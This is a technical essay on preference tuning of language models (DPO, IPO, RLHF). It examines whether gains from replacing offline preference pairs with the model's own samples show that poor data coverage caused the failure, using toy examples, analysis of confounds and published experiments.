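# On-policy versus offline preference data as a confound in explaining why preference tuning fails

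## Background: preference training and three ways it can fail

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. The data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. Developers like this format because people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

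Some models still give bad responses after this stage. The cause may be what the model can represent, the training procedure, or the pairs. Researchers often try to identify the cause by replacing the fixed pairs with pairs of the model's own responses and checking whether the result improves. How much an improvement proves depends on what the training optimises and where its responses come from.

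### From labelled pairs to a policy

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The language model is then a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A labeller (a person, a reward model or an AI judge) looks at two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and picks one. Most preference training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the labeller prefers $y_1$ with probability

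$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is 2 higher has about an 88% chance. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change it.

Two-stage RLHF begins by fitting a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that outputs one score for a prompt and a response. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one, developers choose $\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. The reward model then stands in for the labeller. The policy generates responses, the reward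 model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores under the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate.

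For any reward function $r$ this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Raising a response's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its probability relative to the other responses by $e$, about 2.7. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model.

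Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both $Z(x)$ and the separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that depends only on the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference policy:

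$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, \log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $u_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the implicit reward of a response. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with more force on pairs where $y_l$ has the higher implicit reward. The loss constrains only the difference between the two implicit rewards, so both responses can become less probable while the loss falls.

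DPO has a known weakness when labels are unanimous. If $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite reward gap, and the best policy gives $y_2$ probability zero however large $\beta$ is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small datasets produce unanimity by accident: a response that people favour 80% of the time can easily win all of its few recorded comparisons. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target. Define

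$$h_\theta(y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(h_\theta(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2},$$

where $\tau$ plays the part that $\beta$ plays in DPO. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a labeller who always prefers $y_1$, DPO drives the probability of $y_1$ to 1 at any $\beta$. IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% when $\tau = 1$.

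### The source of the responses is a separate choice

Either loss can be applied to responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ from any source. A developer can take them from a public dataset, or draw two new responses from $\pi_\theta$ at every step and have a labeller rank them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares these approaches using the same IPO loss and the same available settings for both, but a different sampling distribution $\mu$ for the responses.

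*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and on-policy pairs by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, IPO and a related loss named SLiC, keeping the total number of pairs equal. With on-policy pairs, the average win rate against reference texts over three tasks rose from 77.2% to 88.3% for DPO, from 80.1% to 90.9% for IPO and from 82.6% to 89.3% for SLiC, so the effect of the data source is not limited to one loss. These gains may be overstated, because one reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, and on-policy training gives a policy more opportunity to fit that model's quirks.

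There is a complication for IPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, a 2024 paper on online training, writes the policy that IPO aims at, for a fixed $\mu$, as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\; p(y \succ y')\right),$$

so a response scores well by beating whatever $\mu$ tends to produce. With three or more responses, a new $\mu$ generally means a new target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this dependence to separate the influence of the sampler from that of the reference policy. DPO's target does not move in this way as long as Bradley-Terry holds, the policy can represent the optimum, and $\mu$ gives every response some chance of appearing. Replacing the pairs in an IPO run can therefore change the goal of training as well as the information available for reaching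 it.

### Offline, off-policy, online, on-policy

"Offline" and "online" describe when preference data are collected, while "off-policy" and "on-policy" describe who or what wrote the responses, though people often use the two pairs of terms interchangeably. Offline data are pairs that developers collected before training and never refresh. Online training samples and labels new responses as it goes, and is usually called "iterative" if it does so in a few large rounds. In the standard reinforcement learning definitions (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), the target policy is the one the algorithm is trying to improve, and the behaviour policy is the one that generates the samples. Data are on-policy when these two policies are the same or nearly the same, and off-policy when the responses came from another model, a person or a much older copy of the policy.

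Online training can therefore be off-policy. A developer who requests new answers from a stronger model every week and trains on them is collecting data online, but the policy under training wrote none of those answers. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) mix the two sources in *Direct Nash Optimization*. Most of their responses come from the current policy, in large batches, and others come from GPT-4 as a teacher. They call the method "batched on-policy" and concede in a footnote that they are using the term loosely.

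The borderline case is also the standard recipe for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling two responses per prompt from the reference policy, labelling them, and training on the resulting fixed dataset. The data are offline throughout, but the pairs are exactly on-policy at the first gradient step because the policy is still identical to the reference policy. They gradually become off-policy as the policy moves away, and do so sooner with a high learning rate or a weak penalty. A public dataset of another model's answers is off-policy from the start. The offline runs of Xu and colleagues belong to the borderline case because their pairs came from the SFT model. The gains they report over these runs therefore measure the benefit of refreshing the data, and the benefit of on-policy data over another model's data could well be different.

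Papers use "online" and "offline" loosely, so readers have to check each paper's set-up. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, finds no agreed definition of "online" and notes that some researchers count RLHF as offline if its reward model stays fixed. *Humanline* (2025), like much of the literature, shortens "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline". By the definitions above, the second stage of RLHF is online and on-policy, with the reward model as labeller, even though the pairs used to train that reward model are offline.

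### Three kinds of failure with one symptom

A prompt with only three possible answers can show how different faults produce the same bad behaviour, in which a tuned model still gives a bad answer more often than a good one. The answers are good (G), mediocre (M) and bad (B), and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The labeller always prefers G to M and M to B. Training uses the IPO loss with $\tau = 0.5$, so the target for $h_\theta$ is 1. If the pairs compare G with B and everything works, G ends at 35% and B at 33%.

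A **capacity limit** means that no setting of the trainable parameters yields the wanted policy. Theorists call this misspecification, and they call its absence realizability. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes realizability as $\pi^* \in \Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the parameters can express. Suppose the only trainable parameter makes long answers more or less likely, and G and B are equally long. Then B remains 2.5 times as probable as G at every setting, and the loss on a G-B pair stays at 1. More pairs or training steps cannot help. The limit applies to the *trainable* parameters, so a very large model with a small adapter (a small set of added weights, trained while the rest stay frozen) can have it too.

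In an **optimisation failure**, a parameter setting with lower loss and the wanted behaviour exists, but training does not reach it. As a toy case, suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, and we train on G-B pairs by gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. G overtakes B at step 61. A run that stops at step 20 leaves B at 40% and G at 28%, with a loss of about 0.2 that could still fall to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss is convex in such logits, so it has no false minima to get stuck in, and training can fail here only by stopping early or using a bad step size. That proof does not apply to the weights of a neural network.

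**Data-determined failure.** Training minimises the loss on the given pairs, but those pairs do not uniquely determine the wanted policy. If the logits are still free and the dataset compares only G with M, training reaches a loss of exactly zero and ends with G at 33%, M at 18% and B at 49%. Any policy in which G is about 1.8 times as probable as M also has zero loss, whether B gets 1% or 99%. In theoretical terms, the data lack coverage of B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of this form, in which the sampler never produces one of three responses, and find infinitely many minimisers.

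DPO can fail even more severely here. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse a policy with one free parameter per response, trained on pairs that share no responses with one another. They prove that some policies that minimise the DPO loss put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the dataset and almost none on the preferred responses in it. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but does not exclude it. The assumption of one parameter per response is crude, but Fisch and colleagues defend it by noting that real datasets usually have one label per pair, while the policies have billions of parameters.

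These definitions do not cover failures caused by the objective itself. In the toy example, setting $\tau = 1$ lowers the target for $h_\theta$ to 0.5. If we then train on G-B pairs with free logits until the loss is zero, B still has 41% and G only 27%, because the reference policy favoured B by a log-ratio greater than 0.5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, in general, zero IPO loss leaves the worse response more probable whenever the reference policy favoured it by a log-ratio greater than $1/(2\tau)$. The model, the optimiser and the choice of pairs do not cause this failure, and fixing it requires a different loss or a smaller $\tau$.

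The faults can also combine. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) trains a single-parameter policy over three responses. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the second response 48% probability and reaches an expected reward of 1.17. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, it gives the first response 47%, ranks the three responses in the wrong order, and reaches an expected reward of only 0.895. The policy has limited capacity in both runs, but how much harm this does depends on the data.

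### Why the diagnosis matters

Each kind of failure needs a different fix. A capacity limit calls for a larger model or adapter, an optimisation failure for a different optimiser, schedule or loss, and a data-determined failure for new preference pairs. Sampling and labelling new pairs is wasted effort if the data are not the problem. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a case where the policy class is too small and online DPO, even with a specially designed sampler, performs no better than offline DPO and worse than two-stage RLHF. Increasing model size can also fail to help. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training persisted when they enlarged their policies.

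The training loss helps only a little with diagnosis. In the toy example, it is stuck at 1 under the capacity limit, 0.2 in the interrupted run, and zero when the pairs omit B. For a real language model, nobody knows the lowest loss the parameters can reach, so a disappointing loss is equally consistent with a capacity limit and an optimisation failure. A loss near its minimum suggests a problem with the data or the objective, but developers seldom know when the loss is that low. Intervening on the data directly is attractive for this reason. If a model answers B half the time, sampling from it will put B into the new pairs.

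## Replacing fixed pairs with the model's own samples: the experiment and the argument

In the three-answer example, training on pairs that compared only the good answer G with the mediocre answer M left the bad answer B at 49%. Suppose the developer now draws pairs from the reference policy, discards any with two identical answers, and has the labeller rank the rest. About 81% of the remaining pairs include B. Minimising the same IPO loss on them, with the same model and optimiser, gives G 39%, M 35% and B 26%, which nearly halves the rate of bad answers.

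This is a data swap, and the obvious diagnosis is correct here because the old pairs' only flaw was that they lacked B. The same result is harder to interpret with a real language model, because a swap usually changes several things besides the responses, and some of those changes can produce an improvement on their own.

### Three ways to run the swap

Every version of the experiment begins with a model that behaves badly after training on offline pairs. The researcher returns to the checkpoint where that training started, keeps the prompts, and discards the old responses. A copy of the model then writes new responses, a labeller ranks them, and training proceeds with the same loss. The versions differ in how often that copy receives the latest weights. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, express this as $s$, the number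 of gradient steps between updates to the copy.

The version that needs the least compute regenerates the pairs once, before training, so $s = \infty$. This is the standard DPO recipe of sampling from the reference policy. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by the sources of their responses and labels, contrasts this recipe with datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose pairs come from two different models. Moving from an UltraFeedback-style dataset to the model's own samples therefore changes which model generates the responses and also makes both responses in a pair come from the same model.

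In iterative rounds, the researcher trains the model on one large batch of pairs it generated, samples a new batch from the resulting model, labels it and trains again. Many such recipes also replace the reference policy with the latest model at the start of each round.

The third version samples at every step, so $s = 1$. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Each iteration picks a prompt, draws two responses from the current policy, asks an AI annotator which is better, and takes one gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair. The gradient treats the two responses and the label as constants, so each update is an ordinary DPO update. But the distribution of pairs changes with the policy, so the run as a whole is not gradient descent on a single fixed loss.

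Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of mismatch between preference data and the model being trained. An initial shift is present from the start when another model wrote the dataset, and a gradual shift builds up during training. Regenerating the pairs once removes only the initial shift. Regenerating them in rounds also reduces the gradual shift, and sampling at every step nearly eliminates it. The initial shift can be large, as in their test where GPT-2 Large gave clearly lower log-probabilities to summaries written by PaLM 2-S, a Google model, than to its own.

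Some researchers swap only half of each pair, keeping a fixed set of good responses as $y_w$ and sampling $y_l$ from the current policy. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that this comes close to plain supervised fine-tuning. When $\beta$ is small, the sigmoid factor in the DPO gradient stays near 1/2 for every pair, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

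If $y_l$ comes from $\pi_\theta$ itself, the second term averages to zero because the probabilities sum to one. The first term is the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, and the next-order correction is a KL penalty. The experimental results are consistent with this. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, with a correction for length, half-swapped DPO raised the score from 12.7 to 37.6, and continued SFT on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8. An improvement from this half-swap comes mostly from imitating good answers, so it is very weak evidence about on-policy data.

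### The argument from an improvement to a cause

Researchers who read an improvement as a sign of poor coverage rely on an argument like the following.

1. Between the two runs, only the responses in the pairs changed.
2. With the new pairs, the same model and optimiser reached a better policy.
3. So neither the model nor the optimiser was incapable of reaching that policy. (*Deductive, from 2.*)
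4. What changed about the responses is their coverage.
5. So poor coverage caused the original failure.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims, which a reader can check against the training configuration and the evaluation. Step 3 is the only inference that follows by logic alone. If training on the new pairs produced a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{on}}$, that policy belongs to $\Pi$, the set of policies the trainable parameters can express. Writing $J$ for whatever measure of quality the researcher uses and $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ for the policy from the old pairs,

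$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\mathrm{on}}) \;>\; J(\pi_{\mathrm{off}}).$$

A capacity limit therefore did not force the old run to end as low as it did. This holds even if step 1 is false, provided that both runs trained the same parameters. But the conclusion covers only the policy that the new run reached, which may still fall well short of the one the developer wanted. It also leaves open whether the optimiser could have reached $\pi_{\mathrm{on}}$ by training on the old pairs, since those pairs gave it a different loss to minimise.

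Steps 1 and 2 together support the claim that replacing the responses caused the improvement, as long as the improvement is larger than the variation between repeated runs. That variation can be large. Lanchantin and colleagues report that their DPO runs often became unstable and suddenly diverged, so one run per condition is weak evidence.

Step 4 is an interpretation, because on-policy responses differ from the old ones in quality and style as well as coverage. If the two responses in each old pair came from different models, a policy could lower its loss partly by learning to tell the two models' styles apart, and self-generated pairs remove that shortcut. Calling all of these differences "coverage" makes step 4 true by definition and step 5 uninformative.

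Step 5 also assumes that a change which helps must have reversed whatever went wrong. The three-answer example is a counterexample. With $\tau = 1$, G-B pairs left B at 41% and G at 27% because the objective's target gap was too small. Replacing those pairs with samples from the reference policy, at the same $\tau$, gives B 38% and G 29%. The swap helps a little, but correcting the target gap requires a smaller $\tau$.

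Faults in the objective may not be so easy to correct. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a limitation of a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the reference policy is optimal on some prompts and poor on others, then under mild assumptions any minimiser that improves on the poor prompts must get worse on the optimal ones, because the loss applies the same regularisation to both. Replacing the pairs doesn't change the loss, so this fault remains. But the new pairs could reduce the harm it does, and under the argument, the whole improvement would then count as an effect of coverage.

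### What else changes along with the responses

Step 1 is the easiest to test, and it often fails in published experiments. At least six other things tend to change when a researcher replaces the fixed responses with the model's own samples.

New responses need new labels, and collecting them from people at every gradient step is too expensive, so a reward model or AI judge usually replaces the old dataset's human labellers. The new labels can be better or worse than the old ones, and they can also agree more with the judge that evaluates the result. The simplest control is to relabel the old pairs with the new labeller before running the offline arm, and to evaluate both arms with a different judge. Alternatively, a researcher can train a reward model on the old pairs and use it to label the new ones, as in a matched DPO comparison by Swamy and colleagues.

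The quality gap within each pair also changes. A common recipe samples $N$ responses, scores them, and pairs the best with the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8. The chosen response also improves, from about 0.6 to 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Pan and colleagues separated these two effects using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while holding the gap nearly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. Matching the quality of the chosen responses is therefore more important than matching the gap, and a researcher can do it by scoring old and new responses with one reward model and selecting pairs with similar scores.

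They also ran something close to a matched swap, mixing on-policy rejected responses into 10% of the data while holding the average score of the chosen responses constant. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor, so the source of the responses has some effect beyond the quality of the chosen ones. In the high-quality condition, however, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

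A run that samples at every step almost never repeats a pair, while an offline run may pass over its dataset many times and overfit. Online runs also often last longer. To control for these differences, a researcher can generate as many distinct offline pairs as the online run will use and train both for the same number of steps. *BPO*, for example, uses equal pair counts, which rules out one version of the explanation that online runs do better because they have more data or train longer.

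Resetting the reference policy each round weakens the KL penalty. Suppose that every round reaches its optimum for the same reward $r$. Then $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$, the second round starts from $\pi_1$, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Four rounds with resets thus have the same target as one round with $\beta$ divided by four. Resets can therefore improve the model without any new responses. In the three-answer example, with $\tau = 0.5$, training on G-B pairs ended with G at 35% and B at 33%. A second round on the same pairs, with the first round's result as the new reference policy, raises G to 53% and lowers B to 18%. To control for this effect, researchers can keep the original reference policy in both arms, reset it on the same schedule in both, or tune $\beta$ separately for each.

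The order of the data changes because an online run trains on responses from a weak policy first and from a better one later. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of this order by saving all the pairs from an online run and training a new model on them in random order.

Length is harder to control because it can drift during the run. Many labellers favour longer responses, so each time the sampler is updated, it can produce longer text for the labeller to reward. Researchers can match the lengths within the training pairs, or at least compare the final models on responses of equal length.

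*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which studies how to choose pairs in online DPO, has the kind of design that a data swap needs. Every run generates responses on-policy and uses the same prompt pool, starting and reference policy, and optimisation budget. Only the selection strategy and the judge that guides it vary, and a separate judge scores the results. A data swap would instead hold the judge and selection strategy constant and vary the source of the responses.

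### An online run with a new labeller

Guo and colleagues' 2024 experiments helped establish the view that offline data hold DPO back. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in its family, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. For the offline arm, they used existing datasets with human labels. For the online arm, they used the same prompts but sampled two responses from the current policy at every step and used the much larger PaLM 2-L to choose between them. Both arms used the SFT model as the reference policy.

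Human raters strongly favoured the online models. On TL;DR, online DPO won 64% of comparisons with offline DPO, lost 8% and tied the rest. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. Online IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions on TL;DR by similar or larger margins. The offline DPO run on TL;DR began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, and the online run overtook it after 4,000. The human comparisons used the best online and offline models, so late overfitting alone does not explain the result.

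The labeller could account for much of the improvement. When Guo and colleagues repeated the online TL;DR run with smaller annotators, its win rate against offline DPO, as judged by another AI model, fell from 82% with PaLM 2-L to 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters likewise scored overall quality at 3.95 out of 5 for the online run with the large annotator, 3.46 for the offline run, and 3.41 for the online run with the smallest annotator. On this task, replacing the old responses brought no benefit when the new labels came from a model the same size as the policy.

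On-policy responses may still have helped by compensating for poor labels, since the small annotator was probably a worse judge than the people who labelled the offline data. On the helpfulness task, a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons even with the smallest annotator, and in 89% with the largest. Separating the effect of on-policy responses from that of annotator quality would take a fourth condition, in which PaLM 2-L relabels the old pairs and the model trains on them offline.

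The arms also differ in other ways. By Guo and colleagues' count, 2,000 steps of online training use about 256,000 samples, all of them new. Their online models write considerably longer responses, but when the team grouped the TL;DR responses by length, human raters still scored online DPO above the other methods in every group.

### Iterative rounds on safety, dialogue and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues, a different group from the *BPO* team, tested the mismatch between model and data by changing each in turn. Their main dataset, SafeRLHF, has over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Their starting model, Llama 2 7B after SFT on the general instruction dataset Alpaca, gave safe responses 41.6% of the time, and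 DPO raised this only to 55.4%.

They first moved the model towards the data by adding a round of SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. DPO from this new starting point reached 71.8%. Some of the gain may reflect a safer starting model. They list an SFT model, apparently this one, at 52.1%. If it is the same model, it was already about ten points safer before DPO began.

Next they trained the model on its own responses. Starting again from the safer SFT model, they generated responses, labelled them with a learned reward model, trained with DPO, and repeated the process with the latest model as the reference policy. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two and 99.9% after four. These figures should be compared with the earlier run's 71.8%, because both runs started from the same SFT model.

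The iterative run differed from the offline run in several items on the list at once. It used a learned reward model instead of the dataset's labels, updated the reference policy every round, and trained for four rounds instead of one. The first round accounts for about half of the gain, and the updates can't explain that half because the first round uses the original reference policy. The change of labeller still could, since the first round also uses the reward model.

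Another result in the same experiment makes coverage a less convincing explanation. Xu, Fu and colleagues also improved the offline run by deleting data. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. Deletion adds no new responses, yet it produced most of the gain that four rounds of new responses did. The remaining pairs all compare a safe response with an unsafe one, so their labels concern only safety.

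The deletion run and the iterative run also both ended up less helpful than the offline run. On a helpfulness score where higher is better, the offline run scored −1.62, the run after both deletions −2.86, and the final iterative model −2.96. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for the second stage of RLHF, reached +4.47 from the same SFT model, with a safety rate of 99.6%. Step 2 of the argument is therefore true of the iterative run only if "better" means safer. The reward model's labels may have put more weight on safety than the original labels did, which would be an effect of the labeller.

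On HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons of dialogue responses, the size of the improvement depends on the judge. A reward model that had no part in training scored offline DPO at 0.611 and iterative DPO at 0.678. When GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with the SFT model's on 100 queries, the offline model won 53% and the iterative model won 54%.

Programming problems allow a cleaner test of the labeller, because test cases can check whether a program works. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% after SFT. Offline DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs reduced this to zero, and the model produced many meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO reached 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. Poor coverage can explain at most a small part of this failure, although the five-step argument would blame coverage because the score rose from zero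 to 3.2%. Even with almost perfect labels, the iterative model remained far worse than the model it started from, and the PPO result shows that the same network can do much better.

The pattern was similar on APPS, another set of programming problems, where iterative DPO did worse than SFT at every model size. On introductory problems, scores fell from 30.0% to 20.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 34.2% for the largest. These preference pairs were not fully on-policy, because Xu, Fu and colleagues inserted a correct solution from the dataset whenever the model had failed to write one.

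### Changing only how often the sampler is refreshed

Lanchantin and colleagues come much closer to satisfying step 1. All their runs start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and even the offline arm trains on that model's own responses. Every arm uses the same labeller and the same rule for forming pairs. For mathematics, a program checks each answer, and a random correct response is paired with a random incorrect one. For general instructions, a reward model scores the responses, and the best is paired with the worst. The arms differ mainly in $s$, the number of steps between refreshes.

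| Refresh interval | Math500 (accuracy, %) | NuminaMath (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | Arena-Hard (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

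The last two columns are instruction-following benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. An older version of GPT-4 gave higher scores but also rated every refreshed arm well above the offline one. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave the online run 83.1% and the offline run 53.2%. The differences on Math500 and NuminaMath are several times the standard errors, but those errors cover variation in the answers sampled from a finished model, not variation between training runs.

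As in *BPO*, the starting model wrote the offline responses, so these results measure only the effect of the gradual shift. In mathematics, updating the sampler every 100 steps was enough to get the full benefit. The advantage also extends beyond DPO, since GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that favours responses scoring above their group's average, did about as well as online DPO.

The mathematics comparison still has a serious confound. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy together with the sampler in the refreshed arms, but kept it fixed in the offline arm. They updated it because online training was otherwise more likely to collapse into very short responses with lower rewards. Early in training, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the pairs favoured brevity. But updating the reference policy also relaxes the KL penalty,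 which may account for part of the five-point gain on Math500. No arm combines old responses with a moving reference policy, so the experiment can't separate this effect from that of fresh responses.

The instruction-following runs avoid that problem because the reference policy stayed fixed in all of them. They also share the same learning rate, $\beta$, batch size and limit of 1,500 steps, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose every checkpoint by the same rule. The arms may still differ in how many distinct pairs they trained on. With 1,000 prompts and 32 per batch, 1,500 steps amount to about 48 passes over the prompts, and the paper does not make clear whether the offline arm drew new responses from the frozen sampler on each pass or reused one set, which would mean far fewer distinct pairs. Responses also grew longer in the refreshed arms because the reward model gave long answers higher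 scores. Lanchantin and colleagues normalised rewards for length when choosing checkpoints and used evaluations that correct for it. This reduces the concern, but they did not match the lengths of the training pairs.

The table below compares the three experiments on each factor, using the instruction-following runs for the last column.

| Factor | Guo and colleagues | Xu, Fu and colleagues (safety) | Lanchantin and colleagues |
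|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Changed from people to PaLM 2-L | Changed from dataset labels to a reward model | Same |
| Gap within pairs | Not matched | Not matched | Same selection rule, but the gap can drift |
| Distinct pairs and steps | New pairs at every step | Four rounds against one | Same step limit, distinct pairs uncertain |
| Reference policy | Fixed | Reset each round | Fixed |
| Order of data | Changed | Changed | Changed |
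| Length | Online longer, but better at equal length | No comparison | Online longer, evaluations correct for length |

The gain in the last column, 22 points on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge, is the best evidence here that refreshing the responses matters in itself, but it does not establish step 4. The best of the policy's $N$ samples improves as the policy does, so a refreshed sampler supplies both better chosen responses and better coverage of what the policy now writes. Using the same selection rule in both arms cannot prevent this. Separating the two effects would require matching the scores of the chosen responses across arms, as Pan and colleagues did in their mixing experiment.

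## Coverage: what a set of pairs can and cannot determine

A data swap is evidence about coverage only if "coverage" means something more specific than "whatever changed about the responses". Reinforcement learning theorists define it as a bound on a ratio of probabilities. We can use that definition to work out which policies a set of pairs fails to rule out, and when new samples would rule them out.

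### A bound on a probability ratio

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the pairs. Its coverage of a policy $\pi$ is the coefficient

$$\kappa_\mu(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where 0/0 counts as 0. A coefficient of 1 means that $\pi$ and $\mu$ are identical. A coefficient of 50 means that some response is 50 times as common under $\pi$ as in the data. If $\pi$ can give a response that $\mu$ never produces, the coefficient is infinite.

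This ratio matters because it limits how much an error can grow between the data and the policy. Write $e(x,y)$ for the error of a reward estimate on one response. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^2\big] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,\mu(y \mid x)\,e(x,y)^2 \;\le\; \kappa_\mu(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^2\big].$$

If an estimate has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the data, its error is at most 0.1 on a policy with a coverage coefficient of 10. If the coefficient is infinite, there is no limit on the policy error.

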